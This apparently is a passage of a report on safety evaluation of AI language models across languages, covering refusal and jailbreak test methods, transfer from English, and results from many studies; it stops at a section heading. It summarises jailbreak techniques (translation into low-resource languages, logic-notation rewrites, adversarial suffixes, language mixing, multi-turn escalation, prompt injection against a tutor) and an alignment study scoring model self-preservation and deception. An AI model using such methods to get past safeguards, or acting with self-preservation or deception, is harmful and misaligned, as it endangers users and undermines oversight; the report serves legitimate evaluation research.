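# Safety Evaluation of AI Models Outside English: What Transfers, What Is Missing and Who Can Test

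## What safety evaluations measure and why the test language matters

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves harmfully. The tester gives the model a fixed set of prompts or tasks, scores the responses by a written rule and reports the result, usually as a percentage. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and universities, companies and government bodies run them afterwards. This report covers large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learn from very large collections of text and respond to instructions in ordinary language.

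People use the same models in dozens of languages, but researchers do most of the testing in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 in the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. English-only papers outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, and half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. The survey leaves out other venues and ends in 2024, but *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models handle requests that would shift power, still describes safety research as centred on English.

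A regulator outside the English-speaking world therefore has to ask about transfer, meaning how far a result obtained in English holds in another language. The question is most pressing for an imported model, which a company built in another country without involving the local authorities.

### From a prompt to a published rate

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot will help people run fake charities. The tester writes 100 prompts that ask for such help and 50 harmless prompts on related subjects, such as how to check that a charity is registered. Software sends each prompt to the chatbot and stores the response. A person or a second model labels every response, and the tester counts the labels. The numbers below are invented.

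| Prompts | Refused | Unsafe response | Irrelevant or garbled | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful, English | 92 | 6 | 2 | – |
| The same 100 inside a jailbreak, English | 74 | 24 | 2 | – |
| 50 harmless, English | 5 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 100 harmful, Spanish | 70 | 6 | 24 | – |

A refusal is a response that declines the request. An over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless prompt, and the five here give a rate of 10%. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce output that its safeguards should block. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from producing harmful output, whether the developer trained it into the model or added it as a filter. The attack success rate is the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that draw an unsafe response. It is 6% for the plain English requests and 24% with the jailbreak. Red-teaming is the deliberate probing of a model for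 such weaknesses by people or programs.

The Spanish row has the same attack success rate as the first English row, but in Spanish the chatbot refused less often and misunderstood 24 prompts. If the developer improves the chatbot's Spanish, some of those 24 responses could become unsafe. For this reason, *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak test for African languages, has a separate label for responses that neither comply nor refuse, and *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate rate for irrelevant or incoherent replies. The two tests also define an unsafe response differently. *XL-SafetyBench* counts partial or indirect guidance as a successful attack, while *TukaBench* requires a response that substantively fulfils the harmful request, so their attack success rates cannot be compared.

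Large evaluations produce more responses than people can read, so they need an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's responses. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) covers more than 7.1 million prompt-response pairs and uses two judges from different model families so that the results do not depend on one family's tendencies. Judges make mistakes, and in the joint test by several governments reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the human label took precedence wherever a person and the judge disagreed.

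Small samples add uncertainty. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval around a rate of 6% runs from roughly 3% to 12%. A model can also answer the same prompt differently on another day, so testers repeat each prompt. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, asks evaluators to repeat prompts, report the uncertainty, and record the model version, the company serving the model, the settings and whether safeguards were on. The guide mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes refusal tests and red-teaming, though the same records matter for both. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

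### Refusal, robustness and alignment

A refusal test measures how a model responds to plain requests, while a robustness test adds jailbreaks to measure how it responds to someone determined to get past its refusals. The invented chatbot scored 6% on one and 24% on the other, and its developer could truthfully advertise either figure.

Neither test measures alignment, which is whether a model pursues what its users and developers intend. An alignment evaluation checks, for example, whether the model deceives them or oversteps its instructions. A model could refuse every request for help with fraud and still falsely tell its user that it had finished a task.

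*LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports an alignment evaluation in six languages. One model held long conversations with the model under test, Qwen3-30B-A3B from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Another model read the transcripts and scored five behaviours from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning worse behaviour. The average score was 2.08 in English and 2.63 in Spanish. Most of that difference came from self-preservation, which scored 1.0 in English and 3.4 in Spanish, while deception toward the user scored 2.41 in both. Because the experiment used only one judge and one model under test, it cannot rule out that the judge marks Spanish transcripts more harshly. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tests sycophancy, the tendency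 to agree with whatever the user believes, using English prompts and translations into Spanish, Portuguese and three other languages.

### Why most safety training is in English

Researchers call a language high-resource if a lot of digital text is available for training and testing models, and low-resource if little is available. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that data is easily available for about 1,500 of some 7,000 living languages, and that the amount of data for a language does not match its number of speakers.

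Yong and colleagues class Spanish as high-resource, alongside English and Mandarin, but this abundance of text has not led to many safety tests. In their survey, Spanish appeared mainly in papers that covered many languages at once, which leaves little room for problems particular to Spanish. Whether Spanish counts as high-resource also depends on the model. Truong and colleagues class it as medium- to low-resource for Qwen3 because they estimate that Chinese and English made up most of the model's training text.

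Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which leaves it able to continue almost anything, including harmful material. They then train it on examples of good responses and on ratings in which people or other models compare two responses, which shifts it towards the preferred kind. Most refusals come from this later stage. Peppin and colleagues, who work at the developer Cohere, describe one method in which a new model learns to imitate a "teacher" model's safe responses to harmful prompts. Human experts judged that this step cut harmful responses to adversarial prompts by 78 to 89% in Aya 101, a model for 101 languages.

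So safety training can work outside English when developers do it, but it requires examples and fluent people to write or check them. Most existing collections of safety examples are in English or Chinese. Generating examples with an existing model leads to the same imbalance, because models write best in the languages that already have the most data.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely occurs outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages. The brief covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking risks. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models with published technical reports. Twenty supported a wide range of languages, but the reports described safety training and red-teaming in more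 than one language for only five. Some developers may do more than they report.

Safety training in English partly carries over to other languages. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) tested a small model from 2024 with 75 harmful requests. The model gave no unsafe responses in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. One machine translated the prompts and another scored the responses, and no speaker of these languages checked the scores, so the figures show that there is a gap but are a poor measure of its size.

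### Translated, adapted and native prompts

A tester can get Spanish prompts in three ways. Suppose an evaluation checks whether a model tells people with urgent symptoms to get help, and its English prompt is "My chest hurts. Should I call 911 or wait until tomorrow?"

A translated prompt renders the English literally, as in "Me duele el pecho. ¿Llamo al 911 o espero hasta mañana?" (My chest hurts. Do I call 911 or wait until tomorrow?). This reads naturally in Mexico, where the emergency number is 911, but oddly in Spain, where it is 112. An adapted prompt for Spain changes the number, and other adaptations might change names, laws or customs. A native prompt has no English original. A Mexican writer might ask "¿Puedo tomar el té que me dio la yerbera con mis pastillas para la presión?" (Can I drink the tea the herbalist gave me with my blood pressure pills?), which raises a real danger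 that a translation of the chest pain prompt would not cover.

Translating a test gives every language the same questions, so testers can compare scores directly. But Peppin and colleagues warn that harmful prompts can lose their harmful intent in translation, or their meaning altogether. A harmless answer to a mistranslated prompt does not show that the model would refuse the original. Adapting the translated prompts fixes some of these errors. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, reviewers checked 720 translated prompts and replaced 28. But reviewing existing prompts cannot cover harms that the English test's writers never considered.

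Prompts written by native speakers can cover local harms. For a collection that Peppin and colleagues describe, paid native speakers of eight languages, including Spanish, wrote harmful prompts and marked each harm as "global" or "local". Local details can be small, as in Choi and colleagues' example of a model that recommends chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where the flowers signify death. Because each language has different prompts, however, results are harder to compare across languages.

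### From "safe in English tests" to "safe here"

Suppose a developer in the United States trains a model and a bank in Peru builds it into a Spanish-language app. The bank is the local deployer, the organisation that offers the model to local users. The developer's report gives a refusal rate of 98% on harmful prompts in English. A Peruvian regulator reading that report can conclude that the app is safe for the bank's customers only if six assumptions hold.

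- The app runs the model version that the developer tested. One product name can cover several versions, and NAAIMES warns that different companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. Other firms also retrain models. Meta reported red-teaming Llama 3 in eight languages, and developers later adapted it to Indonesian, which Yong and colleagues note was not one of them.
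- The same safeguards are on, and they work in Spanish. A bank that runs its own copy of a model may leave out the developer's filters. The Frontier Model Forum says it remains unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the filters or both, and recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.
- The test covers the harms that matter locally. Gaikwad argues that a benchmark, a standard reusable test, can only find the harms its authors listed, and that those lists today reflect English, US and UK law and Western institutions. The comparison is with pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and dangerously low oxygen went undetected in Black patients at nearly three times the rate in white patients.
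- Local attackers use the methods in the test. Many people mix two languages in one sentence, and researchers have found that such mixing can defeat safeguards that hold in either language alone.
- The scoring is reliable, in English and in Spanish. The Frontier Model Forum advises validating an automated judge separately for each language.
- The law draws its lines in the same places. Rules on blasphemy, photography and insults to a monarch differ between countries, so a response can be lawful where the developer wrote the test and unlawful where the customer reads it. In the opposite case the model refuses things that local law allows.

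If the regulator were 90% sure of each assumption and the assumptions were independent, the chance that all six hold would be about 53%. In practice they are not independent, because a developer that neglects Spanish in training may well neglect it in its filters and judges too. When an assumption fails, the English figure no longer supports the claim that the app is safe, though the app is not necessarily dangerous. A bad English result is more informative than a good one, because a model that fails in the language with the most safety training gives little reason to expect better results in other languages.

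No single party can check all six. The developer usually holds the full results, including the prompts, responses, scores and exact model version, and publishes a summary. Developers increasingly keep prompts on the most dangerous subjects private, partly because they can contain sensitive detail. The deployer knows how it configured the app and what customers complain about, but often can access the model only through a paid connection to the developer's servers. The regulator knows the local law and may know the local harms, but its power to demand the other information varies by country. Joint testing gives a government some access, on terms largely set by others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that in the governments' joint test, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform, while Kenya annotated and analysed the Kiswahili responses and had no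 documented right to renew its access to the models.

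## Jailbreak experiments across languages

The most direct way to measure transfer is to give a model the same harmful requests in English and in other languages, then compare how often it responds unsafely. Any difference should come from the language or from something that changes with it, such as the quality of the translation. Researchers began running these experiments on commercial chatbots in 2023. Reviewers still cite the first results, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) opens its account of multilingual jailbreaks with them, but the models tested are now several generations old.

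### The 2023 results

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, an English test set, into twelve languages. They then translated GPT-4's responses back into English, and people labelled each one as a bypass, a refusal or unclear.

In English, fewer than 1% of the instructions got past the safeguards. The rate was 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of instructions that worked in at least one of these four languages, which is the success rate for an attacker who tries each in turn. The comparable rates were still far lower, at 22% for the four mid-resource languages and 11% for the four high-resource languages. Reviews often compare the 79% with a different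 figure, that no high- or mid-resource language exceeded 15%, which is for languages taken individually.

The results for Guarani, an official language of Paraguay, show why all such figures are hard to interpret. About two thirds of GPT-4's responses in Guarani were unclear, and it often identified the language or translated the request instead of answering it. The 16% therefore partly reflects GPT-4's limited ability in Guarani. The study did not include Spanish. The most closely related of the twelve languages was Italian, at 0.6%.

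*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, introduced a test set called MultiJail. It has 315 English prompts, most of them opening lines from conversations in which people tried to get harmful output from a model built by Anthropic. Native speakers translated the prompts into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The team tested GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT, and the same version of GPT-4 that Yong and colleagues had used. An automated judge scored the responses after they were machine-translated into English.

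The team first ran the plain translations, to represent someone who gets an unsafe response without trying to defeat the safeguards. GPT-4 gave unsafe responses to 1.0% of the prompts in English, an average of 3.6% in the three high-resource languages and 10.2% in the three low-resource ones. GPT-3.5's rates were 0.6%, 4.3% and 14.9%. The team then added an English jailbreak text from a public website to every prompt. GPT-3.5's unsafe rate rose to 72% in English and averaged 81% across the nine other languages. For GPT-4 the two figures were 28% and 41%. In both models, the jailbreak text raised the unsafe rate more than the change of language did.

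The two studies found similar rates for GPT-4 in the languages they both tested. Yong and colleagues report 13.3% in Bengali, 2.7% in Mandarin and 0.6% in Italian, while Deng and colleagues report 12.7%, 3.5% and 2.5%. This agreement, despite different prompts and translators, suggests that the choice of languages explains much of the gap between the 53% in Zulu in the first study and the average of 10% in low-resource languages in the second. The resource labels are also loose, since Yong and colleagues class Bengali as mid-resource and Deng and colleagues class it as low-resource.

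### Plain translation against newer models

Simply translating a harmful prompt now works less well as a jailbreak against commercial models. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven of these models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They used the 47 MultiJail prompts that machine translation preserved best. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful responses to more than 10% of prompts in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Those rates amount to only about eight and six responses. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant.

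Marx and Dunaiski contrast their Kiswahili results with a rate of 83.49% that they attribute to GPT-3.5 in 2023. That cannot be the rate for plain translation, where GPT-3.5 averaged 14.9% across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Bengali's rate was 28.3%, so the rate for Swahili (another name for Kiswahili) was at most about 16.5%. The larger figure appears to come from the runs with added jailbreak text. The comparison therefore understates how safely GPT-3.5 handled plain harmful requests in Kiswahili in 2023 and overstates the improvement since then.

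Models whose weights anyone can download vary more. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports attack success rates for eight of them on translated harmful prompts. Qwen-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss stayed below 1% in English, Albanian, Amharic, Arabic, Bengali and Chinese. Olmo-32B's rate rose from 4.1% in English to 15.6% in Bengali and 17.6% in Albanian, while Llama-70B's fell from 11.9% in English to 1.7% in Czech and 0.8% in Estonian. Koyejo (2026) also found 22 of 61 model configurations more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* Some of the low rates need careful interpretation, because a model that produces gibberish leaves fewer responses to score. Apertus-70B, another of the eight models, got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts.

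*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports a narrower result for Spanish, from an experiment that translated only parts of each prompt into Spanish or Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the prompts in all nine arrangements, including the all-English one. Other models refused less consistently. A lower refusal rate does not by itself mean that a safeguard failed, since a model can respond without producing harmful content.

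### Ten languages, two attacks and two defences

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) is the fullest published comparison that includes Spanish. It covers six models from 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The tests used all 520 AdvBench instructions and 200 from HarmBench, a more varied set that includes crime, hacking, misinformation, weapons and harassment. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that drew an unsafe response without a jailbreak.

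| Language | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4 | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0 | 6.0 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 13.5 |
| Spanish | 4.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| German | 3.0 | 2.5 | 17.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| Chinese | 5.5 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 3.5 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| Arabic | 5.5 | 2.0 | 15.5 | 7.5 | 19.0 | 13.5 |
| Turkish | 6.0 | 5.0 | 26.5 | 12.5 | 46.5 | 28.0 |
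| Korean | 5.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 6.5 | 42.5 | 24.0 |
| Bengali | 8.0 | 1.5 | 44.5 | 15.5 | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Swahili | 5.5 | 6.0 | 17.0 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 33.0 |
| Telugu | 4.0 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 35.5 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

For plain requests, the English results predicted the Spanish results fairly well. The average unsafe rate across the six models was about 7% in both languages, and on AdvBench no model had a higher rate in Spanish than in English. The two closed models, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, stayed at or below 8% in every language. The Qwen and Llama models did much worse in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, and even in Turkish, which the team classes as medium-resource, Llama 8B gave unsafe responses to nearly half the requests.

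A single rate from this table may not hold in another test of the same model. Atil and colleagues found rates of 6% in English, 45% in Swahili and 54% in Bengali. In a small test that used the same Llama 8B model and also drew its requests from HarmBench, Gaikwad found 0% in English and 10.7% in both Swahili and Bengali. Both tests showed higher rates in Swahili and Bengali than in English, but the rates for those two languages differed by a factor of four or five. The tests used different selections of requests and different scoring procedures.

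Atil and colleagues then added two jailbreaks from other researchers. One rewrites a request in formal logic notation. The other surrounds the request with adversarial text that its inventors had tuned against GPT-4o. The next table gives the unsafe rates on HarmBench, in percent.

| Model | Logic, English | Logic, Spanish | Adversarial text, English | Adversarial text, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
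| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 44.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 80.0 | 57.5 | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 59.5 | 32.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| Llama 8B | 74.0 | 69.0 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| Llama 70B | 66.5 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 23.5 |

Five of the six models were somewhat safer in Spanish than in English under both attacks. Sonnet 4 was the exception, and it matters most to a regulator because it had the best English results. The adversarial text failed on all 200 English requests but worked on 29 of the 200 Spanish ones. On AdvBench, it worked on 0.2% of requests in English and 8.1% in Spanish. In Turkish, Chinese and Swahili, the attack succeeded against Sonnet 4 on 44% to 48% of HarmBench requests. Someone who read only the English robustness results would have concluded that this attack does not work on Sonnet 4. GPT-4o was similarly vulnerable in Bengali, where the attack succeeded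 on 82% of requests, compared with 15% in English.

The attacks also changed which languages looked safest. Across the six models, English was the safest language for plain requests but the least safe under the logic attack, while Telugu moved from third least safe to safest under both attacks. Lemofouet and colleagues summarise the study as finding low-resource languages more vulnerable to these jailbreaks, which does not match this result. Atil and colleagues suggest that models understand complicated prompts better in languages they know well, and so can follow the attack. Telugu's low rates may therefore be due more to models failing to understand the attacks than to models refusing them. The published rates cannot confirm this because they omit how many responses were irrelevant or incoherent. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect when testing national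 security and public safety risks in English and Korean. The models gave less harmful responses in Korean when prompts used jailbreak wording, but removing that wording shrank the difference for closed models and reversed it for open ones.

GPT-4o judged all the responses, including its own. Native speakers also labelled 100 responses in each language checked. Their agreement with GPT-4o, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 in English, 0.82 in Spanish and between 0.70 and 0.76 in the other languages. The team had not found a Swahili speaker, so the Swahili figures are based on GPT-4o's judgements alone.

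The first of the two defences asks the model to check whether its own response is harmful. Against the logic attack on GPT-4o, it worked in both languages, cutting the unsafe rate from 61% to about 20% in English and from 44% to about 14% in Spanish. It was less reliable on the Llama and Qwen models. With Llama 70B and the adversarial text, it lowered the Spanish rate from 23.5% to about 16.5% but raised the English rate from 47.5% to about 85%. With Qwen 7B and plain requests, it raised the unsafe rate in both languages. A company that tested this defence on one model in one language would learn little about how well it works on other models or in other languages.

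The second defence is a small classifier that reads each response and blocks the unsafe ones. The team trained 18 versions of it on Qwen 7B's responses to plain requests. The best versions scored 0.87 and 0.89 out of 1 at recognising unsafe responses to the two jailbreaks, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. On other models' responses to plain requests, the best version scored 0.68, and about 45% of the responses it flagged were acceptable. Every request in the study was harmful, so the team could not measure how often either defence would interfere with ordinary use.

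### Seventy-nine languages and a conditional rate

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, so it did not cover Spanish. Its question is narrower than those of the other studies: how often does a model that handles a request safely in English respond unsafely to a translation of it?

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 harmful prompts in English and gets safe responses to 180 of them. The tester then translates the prompts into a language L, and 45 of those 180 now get unsafe responses.

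*Conditional bypass rate = prompts safe in English but unsafe in L ÷ prompts safe in English = 45 ÷ 180 = 25%*

The calculation excludes the other 20 prompts because they work without translation. This separates the effect of translation from weaknesses the model already has in English. In Migone's study, the mean rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

This measure can overstate the effect of translation because responses and scores vary from run to run, so some of the 180 prompts were safe in English partly by luck. Suppose every prompt has a 10% chance of an unsafe response each time the tester sends it in English. If the tester sends the 180 prompts in English again, about 18 will get unsafe responses, a "bypass rate" of 10% without any translation. Language L would then account for only 15 of the 25 percentage points. Without a repeat run in English to measure this background rate, a reader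 cannot tell how much of the 25% comes from the language.

The correction has a rough upper limit. Real prompts differ, and the first run removes many of the borderline ones, so the repeat run should on average give an unsafe rate no higher than the model's overall rate in English. The correction is negligible for a model that is unsafe on 2% of English prompts but could be large for one that is unsafe on 30%.

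Migone's abstract does not mention a repeat English run, and neither does Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), a company's account of what appears to be an earlier version of the study. It describes prompts from five existing collections, commercial machine translation with human checks on a sample, and an automated judge. It reports more than 210,000 responses, which works out to about 266 prompts for each model in each language. Until someone reports the background rate, it is safer to read 21.9% to 44.4% as the combined effect of translation and ordinary variation than as the effect of language alone.

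Migone found that bypasses cluster in certain language families, and that the pattern is broadly the same across models. Bad translations could produce this shared pattern, since all the models received the same translated prompts, and Migone acknowledges that translation errors are hard to separate from a real effect of language family. The models differed in how strongly they followed the pattern, and these differences remained under every control in the study.

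These rates and the low rates that Marx and Dunaiski found with single MultiJail prompts can both be right. Marx and Dunaiski kept only the best-translated prompts and tested four low-resource languages, whereas Migone's study covers 78, including the language families where bypasses are most common. The prompts and the sets of models also differ. A good MultiJail result for a new model is therefore weak evidence about its safety in Guarani or Quechua.

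### Why the rankings are unstable

Migone used three methods to estimate each model's bypass rate from the same responses. Nine of the ten models changed rank from one method to another.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A answers 180 of 200 prompts safely in English but gives unsafe answers to 45 of those in language L (25%). Model B answers only 120 safely in English and gives unsafe answers to 24 of those in L (20%). B looks better, but A's 180 prompts include many difficult ones that B failed in English, which B's rate therefore excludes. If the tester uses the same responses but compares the models only on the 110 prompts that both answered safely in English, A is unsafe on 16 in L (14.5%) and B on 22 (20%), so A looks better.

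A conditional rate can thus rank a model lower because it is safer in English. A ministry choosing between A and B from a league table could unknowingly pick the model that fails on 80 of 200 harmful requests in English. Before using such a ranking, a buyer would need the unconditional unsafe rates in both languages, the number of prompts behind each rate and the results on a shared set of prompts. If a reasonable change of method alters the order, differences of a few places are not meaningful and the data support at most a broad grouping of models.

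### Conversations, tools, filters and local attacks

Most of these experiments send one prompt and score one response. Marx and Dunaiski also tested longer conversations, in which a user works towards a harmful goal over several turns. They machine-translated 55 conversations from a collection of successful English jailbreaks and ran them on the same seven models. Harmful responses rose to between 52.7% and 83.6% in English, 60.0% and 78.2% in Afrikaans, and 41.8% and 70.9% in Kiswahili. Using conversations that had already worked in English favours high English rates, but the increase over single prompts is very large. A model can look equally safe in English and Kiswahili on MultiJail's single prompts and still fail often in both languages in longer conversations.

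The same researchers then asked native speakers to correct the opening prompt and continue the conversation themselves with three of the models. The average success rate rose from 69% to 89% in Afrikaans and from 49% to 62% in isiZulu. It barely changed in Kiswahili, which had only one tester. Success rates for individual isiZulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%, so the result of a red-teaming exercise can depend heavily on whom the organisers recruit. Marx and Dunaiski also found that automated attacks succeeded less often where the translations were worse. For isiZulu and isiXhosa, machine-translated attacks probably understate what a fluent attacker can do.

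Models increasingly search the web and read pages before they answer, and those pages may be in a language the user did not choose. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) kept harmful requests in English and varied the language of the page the model read. When the page was in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili instead of English, refusals fell from 49.1% to 43.2% of scored answers for closed models and from 21.6% to 14.1% for small open models. They rose slightly for mid-sized open models. Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more harmful answers, but a test that varies only the language of the user's prompt would miss the change.

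Almost all the attacks described so far began in English. Researchers translated English requests or wrapped them in jailbreaks developed and tuned in English. Attackers can also work directly in their own language. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which a small auxiliary model generated attacks in Polish at low cost, and these attacks succeeded significantly more often than those in English. Attackers can also mix languages within a prompt, which *Minionese* (2026) found moderately to highly effective across high- and low-resource languages. Lemofouet and colleagues also give an example of a local harm that translated tests miss, in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people.

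Most of these experiments test models without the finished product's filters. A filter may block attacks that the model would not resist, so a product can be safer than the model's own rate suggests. But a product's defences can also be weaker outside English. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) tested a tutoring system's defences against messages that try to override its instructions. Attackers got past them 25.1% of the time in English and 73.5% of the time in Brazilian Portuguese. Portuguese has plenty of digital text, so the low-resource explanation does not fit this gap well.

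## Why a model's safeguards change with the language

A model can give more unsafe responses in one language than in another for several reasons. The developer may have done too little safety training in the second language, or the model may understand that language poorly. The translator may have changed what the prompt asks for, or the request may seem less harmful in another culture. A regulator needs to know the cause, because more safety training will not fix a mistranslated test. Researchers have looked for the causes in statistical patterns across many responses and in the models' internal activity.

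### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

Koyejo and three colleagues at Stanford University sent each of the 315 MultiJail prompts to 61 model configurations ten times in each of ten languages, and collected about 1.9 million responses. They published the analysis in May 2026 and revised it in August. An automated judge scored the responses, and the team counted a response as safe if it refused the request and gave at most general information. MultiJail has no Spanish prompts, so the analysis includes no estimate for Spanish. Italian is the closest of the ten languages.

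The analysis adapts item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of each question. This formula gives the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt:

*P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])*

- θ (theta) is the model's general tendency to respond safely.
- δ (delta) adjusts that tendency for one model in one language.
- β (beta) is how hard it is to respond safely to the prompt in English.
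- γ (gamma) is the extra difficulty that a language adds for every model and every prompt.
- τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, after the other terms have done their work.
- α (alpha) is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.
- σ (sigma) turns the result into a probability: σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), so 0 becomes 50%.

The team set δ, γ and τ to zero in English, so their values in any other language show the difference from English. In the invented example below, α is 1, and each row adds one term to the row above.

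| Term added | Result inside the brackets | P(safe) |
|---|---|---|
| English: θ = 2, β = 0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Model in this language: δ = −0.3 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Language: γ = 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Single prompt: τ = 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The result inside the brackets falls by 1.5. The model accounts for 0.3, the language for 0.2 and the single prompt (τ) for 1.0, or two thirds. The drop in probability does not divide as neatly, because σ is a curve. τ lowers the probability by 20 percentage points when applied last, but would lower it by 15 if applied first. A tester who saw only the 88% and the 62% might conclude that the model needs more training in this language, when most of the drop comes from one prompt. In the real data τ was usually smaller, with a median size of 0.46.

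The data alone cannot separate a hard language from a set of hard prompts, because the formula's predictions stay the same if γ rises by 0.5 and every τ in that language falls by 0.5. The team therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. In simulations, this worked well when some prompts were harder than in English and others easier, but it did worse than choosing the prompts at random when half of all prompts were harder and none were easier. This makes the split between γ and τ less certain than the overall drop in safety.

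### Models that are less safe in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, each of which is a model with a particular setting for how random its output is. The 22 were all 16 configurations from xAI's Grok family, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic's Claude family. The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, and the four from DeepSeek are one model. When the team kept one setting per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models. Most of the 16 models were their developers' smaller or cheaper versions, such as GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

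The difference was large for Grok, which gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In the versions that do not reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek's rate was about 3% in all ten languages, or roughly nine prompts in each, so a handful of prompts could determine how the languages rank.

Grok's unsafe rates could have been lower outside English because it failed to understand the prompts. The team checked this for Grok alone, in English and three low-resource languages. An automated classifier looked for signs of incomprehension, such as a reply asking for a translation, and found them in 2.2% of responses across the three low-resource languages, with the highest share in Javanese (4.0%). Leaving these responses out changed each unsafe rate by less than one percentage point, and English remained the highest at 22.3%, against 16.1%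 in Javanese. However, the classifier was instructed to treat any refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so it would have missed cases in which Grok half understood a prompt and refused out of caution.

Koyejo's team has no tested explanation for the reversal. The prompts may work best in the language they were written in, but every model received the same prompts and only some showed the pattern. The team repeated the analysis on a second test set, XSafety, and English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. But eight GPT configurations had replaced eight of the Grok configurations in that group. Whether a particular model is less safe in English therefore depends partly on the prompts. A regulator cannot assume that a bad English result means a worse one in the local language.

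Across the ten repetitions, responses were also less stable in low-resource languages, where the same prompt more often drew a safe response on one run and an unsafe one on another. A prompt that draws an unsafe response three times in ten will pass a single-run test 70% of the time. Single-run tests are therefore least reliable in low-resource languages, which also have the fewest tests.

Some information carries over between languages. The team hid all the results for one language, predicted them from the other nine, and repeated this for each language. The predictions scored 0.875 on average at ranking safe responses above unsafe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Results in several languages can therefore help a regulator guess which models and prompts will produce unsafe responses in a new one. They are less useful for predicting the rate of unsafe responses, since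 the score measures only the ranking.

### Translation errors and cultural mismatch

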